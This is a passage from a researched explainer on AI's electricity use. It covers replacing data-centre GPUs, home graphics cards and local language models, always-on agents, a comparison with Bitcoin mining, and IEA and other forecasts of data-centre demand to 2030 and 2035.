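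At present, the electricity saved by replacing old GPUs rarely covers the cost of new ones. If one Blackwell does the work of four Hoppers, the full cost of a new GPU comes to about 49 cents for each Hopper-hour of work, while the old Hopper uses about 13 cents of electricity. New hardware would have to be four or five times cheaper before an owner scrapped working Hoppers just to save power. For most work, the price would probably have to fall further, because four to one is a generous ratio. The B200, a Blackwell GPU, is only 2.3 times as fast as the H100, a Hopper, at 16-bit arithmetic.

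Shortages delay replacement further. SemiAnalysis points out that higher rental prices extend the useful life of existing GPUs, and some customers have renewed H100 contracts until 2028. In a chip shortage, expensive hardware keeps inefficient machines running. Lower prices would remove this obstacle to replacement, but many owners would then sell or rent out their old machines, as SpaceX is trying to do with its H200s.

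Making the new chips also takes energy. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much energy it would take to replace AI chips early, but Works in Progress reports that the first phase of the Arizona plant of TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's processors, will draw 200 megawatts. At that rate, it would use about 1.75 TWh a year, roughly 1 per cent of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

That is small compared with the possible saving. One Blackwell that replaces four Hoppers saves about 39,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so 45,000 replacements would save as much electricity as the factory uses. A factory of that size can make far more chips than that in a year. The comparison leaves out the energy needed to make memory, servers and raw materials, but making these would have to take many times more energy than the factory uses to cancel the saving. Manufacturing energy matters more when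 a new chip is only slightly more efficient than the old one, or when the old one keeps running somewhere else.

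## Does the answer differ for a hobbyist's computer?

The answer does differ for a hobbyist's computer. A home computer holds one or two graphics cards and usually works for only a few hours a day, so cheaper cards can raise one person's electricity use by only a limited amount. A company that saves money on chips can build another data centre. An AI agent that works day and night would remove the limit on hours, but the number of cards would still limit the computer's power use. Home computers also tend to use more energy per answer than busy data centres do.

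### What limits a home computer's power

NVIDIA's fastest consumer card, the RTX 5090, draws up to 575 watts. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, it needs three free expansion slots and a 1,000-watt power supply. Puget Systems, a workstation maker, warns on its product page *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB* that a second card adds heat and may need more power than ordinary power supplies provide.

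The next limit is the wiring. A standard American circuit supplies 15 amps at 120 volts, or 1,800 watts, and the usual rule is to keep equipment that runs for hours to about 1,440 watts. A computer with two 5090s could need almost 1,600 watts. Nearly all of that power ends up as heat in the room. Even a 1,000-watt computer warms a room about as much as a small electric heater, and its fans are noisy.

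Then there is the owner's time. Mills, Curtin and colleagues (2019), in *A Plug-Loads Game Changer*, a study of gaming computers for the California Energy Commission, considered players who spend anywhere from 10 minutes to 7 hours a day on games. (The lead researcher is Evan Mills, not the Mark Mills who expected computers to use half of America's electricity.)

### How buyers used the efficiency gains

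NVIDIA rated its top gaming card of 2017, the GTX 1080 Ti, at 250 watts. The table covers the four generations since then. The power ratings come from NVIDIA's *Compare GeForce Graphics Cards*, and the gaming speeds come from the review site TechPowerUp. The last column assumes that each card draws its rated power.

| Card | Rated power | Speed in games (5090 = 100) | Energy for the same graphics work (2080 Ti = 100) |
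|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | 260 W | 28 | 100 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 350 W | 44 | 86 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 450 W | 76 | 64 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 575 W | 100 | 62 |

The energy needed for the same work fell by 38 per cent, but speed rose 3.6-fold, so the top card's power draw more than doubled. The latest card, the 5090, is barely more efficient than the 4090, since it is 32 per cent faster but draws 28 per cent more power.

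The comparison is much the same for AI arithmetic. NVIDIA lists 3,352 trillion AI operations per second for the 5090 and 1,321 trillion for the 4090, but the 5090 figure is for 4-bit numbers and the 4090 figure is for 8-bit numbers. At equal precision, the 5090 is only about 27 per cent faster.

Buyers could instead have saved electricity by choosing the RTX 5060 Ti, which is slightly faster than the 2080 Ti and is rated at 180 watts rather than 260. Power ratings have also stayed roughly level among cheaper cards: 160 watts for the RTX 2060, 170 for the 3060, 115 for the 4060 and 145 for the 5060.

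### A card used for two hours a day

A 450-watt card that runs for two hours a day uses about 330 kilowatt-hours a year (0.45 × 2 × 365). If it runs all day, it uses about 3,940. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses as much electricity as about 27 million of these cards running two hours a day.

Mills, Bourassa and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Greener Gaming*, used an average American household price of 13.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. They noted that extra electricity costs about 50 per cent more than the average, or roughly 20.5 cents, because of how most tariffs work. The figures date from 2017 and prices have risen since, so the higher price is the safer guide. The table assumes that the card costs $2,000 and lasts five years.

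| | Two hours a day | All day |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per year | 330 kWh | 3,940 kWh |
| Cost at 13.7 cents | $45 | $540 |
| Cost at 20.5 cents | $67 | $810 |
| Card, per year | $400 | $400 |
| Electricity's share of the total | 10–14% | 57–67% |

For a hobbyist who uses the computer two hours a day, electricity is a small part of the cost, as it is in an AI data centre. But cheaper hardware does less to raise the hobbyist's electricity use, because it doesn't give them more time to use the computer.

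Cheaper hardware may lead a hobbyist to buy a bigger card. Digital Trends gives launch prices of $999 for the 360-watt RTX 5080 and $1,999 for the 5090. If prices halved, a gamer with $1,000 to spend could buy the 5090 instead of the 5080, and two hours of use a day would then take 420 kilowatt-hours a year instead of 263, a rise of 60 per cent. If prices halved again, NVIDIA would have no larger gaming card to sell, and the gamer would probably save the money. Most of any further growth in energy use would have to come from people who did not own a powerful card before.

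Prices have risen lately. The Next Web reports that the memory shortage pushed one version of the 5090 to $4,982 in 2026, nearly 2.5 times the original price of NVIDIA's own version. The increase gives people who already own a card no reason to play less, but some would-be buyers will keep using older, less powerful cards.

### How much electricity gaming uses

The best national measurements of energy use by powerful home computers come from gaming. Mills and colleagues tested 26 systems with 37 games. Desktops drew between 34 and 410 watts on average during play, laptops between 21 and 212, and consoles between 11 and 158. Yearly use ranged from 5 to more than 1,200 kilowatt-hours, depending on the machine and its owner's habits.

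*Toward Greener Gaming* estimates that gaming machines in America use 34 TWh a year, or 2.4 per cent of the electricity used in homes. That is less than a fifth of what American data centres used in 2024, although the gaming data are from about 2016 and today's top graphics cards draw far more power. Much of this electricity is not used for playing games. In California, play accounted for 32 per cent of the electricity used by gaming desktops and 41 per cent of that used by consoles, and the rest went to other tasks or idling.

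The energy demand of gaming equipment in California stayed roughly constant between 2011 and 2016, although the number of devices grew. Players were moving from desktops to consoles, which use less power, and displays were becoming more efficient. But Mills and colleagues expected players' rising expectations to offset much of the technical progress, especially on PCs. Their scenarios for 2021 ranged from a 24 per cent fall in demand to a 114 per cent rise. In the scenario with the largest rise, more people took up high-end desktop gaming and virtual reality.

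The same study found that moving a game to a data centre increased its energy use. Under 2016 conditions, streaming to a PC added about 520 watts in the data centre and the network. Each player sees different images, so a server presumably has to draw them separately. A chip running an AI model, by contrast, can share much of its work among many users.

### Energy per answer at home and in a data centre

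A data-centre chip saves energy by reading a model's numbers (its weights) from memory once for many users, which engineers call batching. A home computer with one user usually can't save energy this way because it has only one request to process at a time.

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) measured how answering questions together affects energy use on NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre chip. A model with 8 billion parameters used 6,449 joules per question when it answered one at a time, and 548 joules, about a twelfth as much, when it answered 64 at a time. The chip's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, but it answered about 41 times as many questions per second. For a larger model, the energy per question fell almost 20-fold.

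The researchers also ran the same models on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for desktops and laptops. Without batching on either chip, the B200 data-centre chip gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this advantage and the gain from batching together make the B200 about 27 times as efficient. That figure counts only the energy used by the accelerators. Data centres also use energy for host machines, idle reserves and cooling, but this would have to multiply the total many times over to close the gap.

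A device that draws less power can still use more energy if it takes longer to answer. The study's main measure, "intelligence per watt", divides a model's accuracy by the power the chip draws, so it ignores how long the answer takes. On this measure, an iPhone 16 Pro scored 6.6 times as high as a 220-watt workstation card running the same small model. But the phone took 37 seconds per question and the card took 2.5. Multiplying power by time gives about 350 joules per question for the phone and 550 for the card, so the phone used only about a third less energy, and it also answered fewer questions correctly.

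Measurements on an ordinary gaming card show lower energy figures for short questions. For *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran 18 small models on an RTX 4060 Ti. They gave each model 15 prompts, which asked for anything from one-line facts to long explanations, and repeated the set three times.

| Model | Energy per token | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
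| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.27 J | 0.03 Wh |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 2.48 J | 0.23 Wh |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion, reasoning off | 1.87 J | 0.24 Wh |
| Qwen 3.5, 4 billion, reasoning on | 1.94 J | 1.00 Wh |

The 7-billion-parameter model used about as much energy per prompt as Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours. But Google's figure includes the whole server and the building, and its models are probably much larger. In Mills's tests, the graphics card used 45 to 77 per cent of a desktop's power during gaming. If its share is the same for AI, the whole computer would use 0.3 to 0.5 watt-hours per prompt. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ.

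### Idle time

A home computer can waste far more energy between questions than it uses to answer them. With the 7-billion-parameter model loaded but idle, the 4060 Ti drew about 20 watts, or 480 watt-hours a day, which is enough energy to answer about 2,100 prompts. A computer that answers 50 questions a day but is left ready all the time would use about 40 times as much electricity idling as answering. Switching it off between uses avoids nearly all of this idle use.

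Data centres also waste energy this way when demand is low, but published energy figures often come from busy machines. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026), for example, measures energy per token only after the chips have reached a full batch.

*Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) estimates that a cloud service uses 1.6 watt-hours per query, while very large open models on a Mac Studio, Apple's most powerful desktop, use 5.9 to 10.3. It also estimates energy at lower use, comparing the Mac with an H100 server reserved for one organisation and used only 30 per cent of the time. The paper reports 19 watt-hours per query for the Mac and 37 for the server. Its inputs give about 8 and 16 instead, but the Mac uses about half as much in both cases.

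That result depends on assumptions, because nobody metered either machine. According to the paper, better software could make the server two to four times as fast, and a twofold gain would be enough to erase the Mac's advantage. The paper's estimate of 140 watts for the Mac's M3 Ultra chip also casts some doubt on the Stanford comparison, which lists the smaller M4 Max at 240 watts in one test. The home computer's disadvantage may therefore be less than 27-fold, but it is still less energy-efficient than a busy, shared cloud service on both papers' figures.

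### Would home use replace data-centre use?

Local models can already do much of what people ask of chatbots. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected about a million questions and tested models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each token. The best local model of 2025 answered 71 per cent of the questions successfully, up from 23 per cent for the best one in 2023. Choosing the best of more than 20 models for each question raised the figure to 89 per cent, but the researchers made that choice after seeing the results.

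The researchers then simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. In the baseline, every question went to a model of 235 billion parameters on a data-centre chip that handled 16 at a time. Sending each question to the smallest suitable model, usually on an M4 Max, cut energy use by 80 per cent. A more realistic system, which chose the right model four times out of five, cut energy use by 64 per cent.

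The researchers attribute most of this saving to the smaller models, not to the home hardware. A data centre could run the same small models in large batches and should save even more. The simulation therefore gives good support for using small models but little for moving them into people's homes.

People also have little financial reason to move to their own computers. At 2.48 joules per token, the card uses about 0.69 kilowatt-hours to generate a million tokens from the 7-billion-parameter model, which costs 9 to 14 cents at the household prices above. In August 2025, OpenRouter charged about 14 cents for a million output tokens from a similar model, Qwen3-8B, with the hardware included. Even with a free graphics card, running the model at home would therefore save at most about 5 cents per million tokens.

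Privacy is a better reason to run AI locally. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small businesses, presents local machines as a way to keep sensitive data from outside companies. Some hospitals can't send patient records to a cloud service. When such users buy their own hardware, much of their AI use is new. A small business can at least share one card among its staff and batch some of their work.

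Even when a hobbyist uses a home computer instead of a data centre to answer a question, total electricity use may rise. While chips are scarce, another customer will take the freed capacity, so the data centre uses as much electricity as before and the home computer adds to the total.

### Agents that run all day

Agents work without a person at the keyboard, so they could keep a home computer busy day and night. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list several free programs, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, that let people run personal agents on their own machines. They warn that always-on local agents could raise total energy use even as each query becomes more efficient, but they have not estimated by how much.

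Running a card 24 hours a day instead of two would multiply its electricity use by 12, which is a rough upper bound on the increase. Running constantly at full power, the 450-watt card would use 3,940 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as ten new refrigerators. About 39 million such cards would match the 155 TWh that the world's AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

Real agents would probably use much less, since they spend time waiting for web pages, other programs and their owners. The electricity bill would also discourage many people. For a card that runs all day, electricity costs more than the hardware, so the owner has a reason to choose an efficient model or lower the card's power limit.

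Cheaper hardware matters less for hobbyists than one might expect, because many gamers already own a suitable card that sits idle most of the day. Running an agent on it costs them only electricity, so whether they do depends mostly on how useful the agent is. A lower price could lead people without a card to start, and each new user who runs an agent around the clock would add as much electricity use as a dozen who run one for two hours a day.

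### How Bitcoin mining left the home

Bitcoin mining also began as a hobby. The first miners, in 2009, used ordinary home computers to solve the puzzles that earn new bitcoins. Miners soon moved to graphics cards and then, from about 2013, to chips that can only mine.

The total reward doesn't grow when miners do more computing. The network makes the puzzles harder instead, so each miner's income depends on its share of all the computing. A more efficient chip gives its owner an advantage until the others have bought it too. After that, miners keep adding machines until the cost of running them uses up most of the reward. In the long run:

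**energy use = mining revenue × share spent on electricity / electricity price**

Techopedia describes an estimate of this kind by Digiconomist, a website that tracks Bitcoin's energy use. Digiconomist assumes that miners spend 60 per cent of their revenue on running costs and use one kilowatt-hour for every 5 cents of those costs. If revenue were $10 billion a year, the estimate would be 120 TWh a year, regardless of how efficient the miners' chips were.

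On those assumptions, an average machine earns about 8.3 cents for each kilowatt-hour it uses. A household that pays 13.7 cents loses money even if the machine is free. Once electricity had become the main cost, hobbyists could not mine profitably even with cheap hardware, and mining moved to places with cheap power.

Data since then are consistent with the formula. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report*, mining hardware became 24 per cent more efficient in the year to June 2024, but electricity use rose by 17 per cent, to 138 TWh. The Energy Mag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (2026) reports a preliminary Cambridge estimate of about 190 TWh a year by December 2025. Both figures rely on surveys of mining companies, and the later survey covers just over half of the network's computing power.

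AI computing produces something people want, so AI companies' revenue can grow with the amount of computing they do. If they doubled their computing, they could answer more questions or train better models, and customters might pay more in total. Bitcoin miners would still share the same number of new bitcoins if they all doubled theirs, so the fixed reward puts a ceiling on mining that AI does not have.

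Electricity makes up more than 80 per cent of mining companies' cash costs, which exclude wear on their machines, but only about 7 per cent of the full cost of an AI data centre. Miners can work in basic buildings and shut down when power gets expensive, while AI companies pay extra for reliable power that is available sooner. AI would become more like mining only if hardware became so cheap that electricity took up most of a fixed budget.

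A hobbyist who runs an AI model at home also doesn't compete for a shared prize. The model's answers are just as useful to the hobbyist even if a data centre can now produce them with a tenth of the electricity. Home miners had to quit when they could no longer cover their power bills, but home AI users can continue for as long as they think privacy, control or fun is worth $45 to $67 a year.

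## How much power do forecasts expect AI to use by 2030 and 2035?

The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 to 1,000 TWh of electricity in 2030, twice as much as in 2025. AI-focused centres would use roughly 465 TWh of that, three times their 2025 total. For 2035, the IEA's four scenarios range from about 700 to more than 1,700 TWh for all data centres. Forecasts that extrapolate from the recent growth of the largest AI sites are much higher, but total use is unlikely to grow as fast as use at those sites.

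### Dividing growth in computing by growth in efficiency

The simplest way to forecast AI's power use needs only two growth rates:

**growth in power = growth in operations per second / growth in operations per second per watt**

This is the energy identity restated as growth rates, with PUE counted as part of efficiency.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) has the best public data for this method. It covers about 500 AI supercomputers, meaning groups of AI chips on one campus that can train large models. It fits growth rates to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025.

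| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 2.5-fold | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Number of chips | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Operations per second per chip | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
| Operations per second per watt | 1.34-fold | 1.25 to 1.43 |
| Power | 2.0-fold | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9-fold | 1.8 to 2.1 |

Dividing 2.5 by 1.34 gives growth in power of about 1.9-fold a year, close to the measured doubling. This agreement is a weak test of the formula, because the researchers calculated efficiency by dividing each machine's speed by its power. They also estimated the power of many machines from the number and type of chips. The formula is sound, but the accuracy of a forecast made with it depends on the guess about future growth in computing.

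Most of the growth in power came from using more chips. Chips became 1.6 times as fast and 1.34 times as efficient per year, so power per chip rose only about 1.2-fold. The number of chips rose 1.6-fold.

If computing grew 2.5-fold a year and spending on hardware grew 1.9-fold, the cost per unit of performance fell by about 24 per cent a year. Energy per operation fell by 25 per cent. Spending and power use still roughly doubled every year, because companies bought so much more computing.

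If the elasticity is 1, cheaper hardware accounts for a little under half of that growth in power use, and bigger budgets account for the rest. At that elasticity, companies would have spent the same amounts even if hardware had not become cheaper per operation, so their computing would have grown 1.9-fold a year and their power use 1.4-fold.

### How large the biggest site could become

The fastest machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and needed about 300 megawatts. If trends continue, Pilz and colleagues expect the fastest machine in June 2030 to have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They think companies could probably obtain the chips and the money, but that power will be the main constraint.

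Growth since then has been faster. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record power capacity of computing equipment at a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The analysis runs to 2028, so it includes unfinished sites.

Small differences in the growth rate lead to very different forecasts. The table starts from 300 megawatts in March 2025.

| Growth assumed | Time to double | Largest site in June 2030 |
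|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold a year (bottom of the margin of error) | 18 months | 3.5 GW |
| 1.9-fold a year | 13 months | 9 GW |
| 2.2-fold a year (top of the margin of error) | 10.5 months | 19 GW |
| 2.3-fold a year (Epoch AI's recent trend) | 10 months | 24 GW |

A single 24-gigawatt site by 2030 is hard to believe. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's whole Stargate programme of American data centres to exceed 9 gigawatts in 2029, and only 0.3 gigawatts of it was running in April 2026.

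*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for Epoch AI, gives a more cautious figure. The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year and could reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The largest American power plant can generate only about 7 gigawatts, but Ostrovsky doubts that this will stop AI companies, because they could train one model across several data centres linked by optical fibre.

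None of these rates should be used to project AI's total electricity use. If global AI capacity doubled every year from its 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, it would reach 960 gigawatts by the end of 2030, about a quarter of the world's current average electricity use. The largest site can grow faster than the total because companies are concentrating their chips at fewer, bigger sites. The supercomputer data also cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

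### Counting servers

The IEA uses server shipments to estimate current electricity use and to forecast future use. Market researchers project shipments about five years ahead, taking account of orders and factory capacity.

Suppose manufacturers ship 20 gigawatts of AI servers every year and each server lasts six years. The total capacity in use would grow until retirements matched new deliveries, at 120 gigawatts. If those servers ran as hard as the ones in Epoch AI's cost model, they would use about 850 TWh a year. Electricity use would therefore keep rising for several years after shipments had levelled off.

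The IEA (2026) expects roughly 20 gigawatts a year by 2030 in its central projection, the Base Case. In this projection, shipments of AI accelerators grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grows from 155 to about 465 TWh.

That shipment forecast may be too low. The JPMorgan estimate that Parekh cites is that AI chip shipments will grow 2.3-fold by 2027, three years earlier. The two forecasts may not count the same chips, but if both are roughly right, shipments would have to stop growing after 2027. The IEA also expects growth in AI-focused centres' electricity use to slow from 50 per cent in 2025 to an average of about 25 per cent a year.

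AI accounts for only part of the increase. In the Base Case, electricity use by all other data centres rises from about 330 TWh in 2025 to about 485 TWh in 2030, as much as all the world's data centres, including those for AI, used in 2025.

The growth is also concentrated in the United States and China, which account for nearly 80 per cent of the world's increase between 2024 and 2030 in the 2025 version of the Base Case. The United States adds about 240 TWh, China about 175 TWh and Europe a little over 45 TWh.

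### The IEA's four cases

The IEA published four cases in April 2025 and updated them a year later. The table covers all data centres. The Base Case's 2035 figures follow from the IEA's comparisons with its other cases.

| Case | Main assumptions | 2030 | 2035 | Share of world electricity, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | AI spreads faster, and chip factories and grids expand to keep up | up to 1,250 TWh | over 1,700 TWh | 4.4% |
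| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply | 950 TWh | almost 1,200 TWh | about 3% |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for services as Base, but less energy for each | – | 970 TWh | 2.6% |
| Headwinds | Slower use of AI, less investment and delays in construction | near 700 TWh | 700 TWh | under 2% |

The Lift-Off figure for 2030 comes from the 2025 edition, which projected that electricity use in that case would triple from 415 TWh in 2024. The IEA now expects Lift-Off to be closer to the Base Case in the next few years because chips and power are scarce. It thinks growth could be higher than expected after 2030, when these shortages should ease.

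The 2035 figures are less certain than those for 2030, because industry shipment projections cover only about five years and the IEA has to make its own assumptions about later years. In its Base Case, power use grows by about 14 per cent a year until 2030 and by less than 5 per cent a year after that, though the shipment data don't imply such a sharp slowdown.

In the Headwinds Case, electricity use levels off even though people keep using more AI, because the stock of computing equipment stops growing after 2030 and newer machines do more work with the same electricity. The IEA compares this plateau with the one in the early 2010s. The 700 TWh in this case is still about 44 per cent more than data centres used in 2025.

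None of the four cases changes only the price of hardware, so they can't show how cheaper hardware by itself would affect AI's energy use. Hardware might become cheaper both in the Lift-Off Case, where factories expand, and in the Headwinds Case, where buyers want fewer chips.

### What the High Efficiency Case leaves out

The IEA's High Efficiency Case appears to show that better technology would save more than 200 TWh in 2035, or over 15 per cent. In this scenario, AI developers choose smaller models where they can, software and chips improve faster, and some work moves from data centres to users' own devices.

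But this case holds demand for digital services at the Base Case level, so it assumes no rebound from people using more AI when it gets cheaper. The 200 TWh is the potential saving, and the actual saving depends on where the efficiency comes from and how strongly demand responds to price.

The table gives a rough idea of the difference. It counts all data-centre work as AI, starts from the Base Case figure of 1,200 TWh and assumes that electricity is 7 per cent of the cost.

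| Source of the saving | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA's assumption, with no response to price | 970 TWh | 970 TWh | 970 TWh |
| Chips that use less electricity but cost the same per operation | 980 TWh | 980 TWh | 990 TWh |
| Software that needs fewer operations for the same work | 1,080 TWh | 1,200 TWh | 1,330 TWh |

The IEA's figure is nearly right if the only improvement is that chips use less electricity. If the energy saving comes from better software, which lowers the whole cost of a task, a demand elasticity of 1 would cancel it.

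The IEA recognises this problem elsewhere in its report, saying that efficiency gains are lowering costs and encouraging wider use of AI, an effect it calls the Jevons paradox. It also notes that competition leads companies to offer more powerful models than many tasks need. Its High Efficiency Case is still a useful engineering estimate, but not a forecast of what would happen if AI became cheaper.

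### Gigawatts of capacity and terawatt-hours of use

Commercial forecasts are often in gigawatts, which makes them hard to compare with the IEA's figures in terawatt-hours. One gigawatt of capacity would use 8.76 TWh a year at full power, but about 6.2 TWh at the 71 per cent average load in Epoch AI's cost model.

New sites may use much less than that at first. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that developers often ask for larger grid connections than they initially need and fill the buildings with servers gradually. A forecast of year-end capacity also counts sites that opened in December and used almost no electricity that year. The 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 could use about 260 TWh a year at full power, but AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh in 2025.

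BloombergNEF, an energy research company, forecasts much higher use than the IEA's Base Case. It expects 194 gigawatts for American data centres in 2035. If this is their capacity and they run at 71 per cent of it on average, they would use about 1,200 TWh a year, as much as the Base Case gives for the entire world. If it is their average power draw, they would use 1,700 TWh, close to the IEA's worldwide Lift-Off figure.

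Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Running at an average of 71 per cent of that power, they would use about 620 TWh a year. The IEA's 2025 Base Case implies about 425 TWh for all American data centres in 2030.

Even the 100-gigawatt figure implies slower growth than a doubling every year. If the United States had just half of the world's 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, annual doubling would take it past 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028. Forecasts that seem to extend the same trend can therefore use quite different growth rates.

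### How the forecasts have changed

The IEA has changed its figure for 2030 very little so far.

| IEA publication | Data centres in 2030 |
|---|---|
| April 2025, Base Case | 945 TWh |
| April 2026, Base Case | 950 TWh |
| November 2026, Stated Policies Scenario | about 1,000 TWh |

The newest figure, reported by Euronews, comes from IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), part of the agency's main yearly report, the *World Energy Outlook*. This scenario describes where energy use is heading under policies that governments have adopted or announced. The figure is about 5 per cent higher than the April one, but the two scenarios may rest on different assumptions, so it is not necessarily a revision of the Base Case.

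In April, the IEA kept its central projection almost unchanged because it expected shortages and investors' doubts to hold back construction. Companies' plans could have justified a larger increase. The largest technology companies and some of the firms that rent out AI servers planned to invest $715 billion in 2026. If developers completed every commercial data centre they had planned at the start of that year, the industry's capacity would at least double.

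The record so far gives this caution some support. The IEA's 2025 forecast implied growth of about 15 per cent a year, and electricity use grew by 17 per cent in 2025. If growth stayed at 17 per cent, the total would reach about 1,060 TWh in 2030, not far above the November figure. However, a single year of data is weak evidence about growth over the next decade.

Older forecasts have missed in both directions. Mills's forecast of 1999 was far too high, and the Berkeley laboratory's 2016 projection was too low.

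### What would keep electricity use level

The division method can show how sensitive AI's electricity use is to growth in computing. The table starts with the 155 TWh that AI-focused centres used in 2025 and assumes constant yearly growth rates until 2030. The two rates of efficiency improvement are the low and high ends of the IEA's range for leading chips. The IEA says these gains are gradually slowing.

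| Growth in operations per year | Use in 2030 if efficiency improves 30% a year | Use in 2030 if efficiency improves 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 104 TWh | 72 TWh |
| 40% | 224 TWh | 155 TWh |
| 75% | 685 TWh | 473 TWh |
| 110% | 1,700 TWh | 1,180 TWh |
| 150% | 4,080 TWh | 2,810 TWh |

The Base Case's 465 TWh is consistent with operations growing about 75 per cent a year if efficiency improves at the faster rate. If efficiency improved at that rate in 2025, operations grew by closer to 110 per cent that year. If both rates continued until 2030, AI would use more than twice as much electricity as in the Base Case. The last row applies the growth rate of the leading supercomputers to all AI computing, which would then need several times as much electricity as all data centres used in 2025.

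If efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the number of operations can grow no more than 5.4-fold in five years without raising AI's electricity use. In the Base Case, operations grow about 16-fold. People could still use far more AI than today within that limit if software kept reducing the operations needed for each task, but they would have to stop using most of those savings for longer reasoning, agents and video.

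Much better chips could also keep electricity use level. If operations grew by 75 per cent a year, efficiency would have to improve at the same rate, about twice as fast as it has so far. The IEA mentions two technologies that might bring larger gains. Stacking memory and processors shortens the distance data travels but makes heat harder to remove. Optical links use less energy than electrical ones, and manufacturers expect to start using them between chips in about 2027 or 2028. The IEA is uncertain how much either would affect total electricity use, and neither would help until new machines had replaced many of the old ones.

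At Epoch AI's load, 155 TWh a year would support about 22 gigawatts of servers. If each server lasted six years, manufacturers would have to ship less than 4 gigawatts a year to keep the total at that level, compared with about 20 in the IEA's Base Case for 2030. Shipments that low would require a collapse in AI investment or shortages much worse than those of 2026. With higher shipments, AI would use only 155 TWh a year if servers ran far less of the time or used much less power than their ratings suggest.

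Even then, the total for all data centres would probably rise. If AI-focused centres stayed at 155 TWh and other data centres grew as in the Base Case, the total would reach about 640 TWh in 2030, roughly a third more than in 2025.
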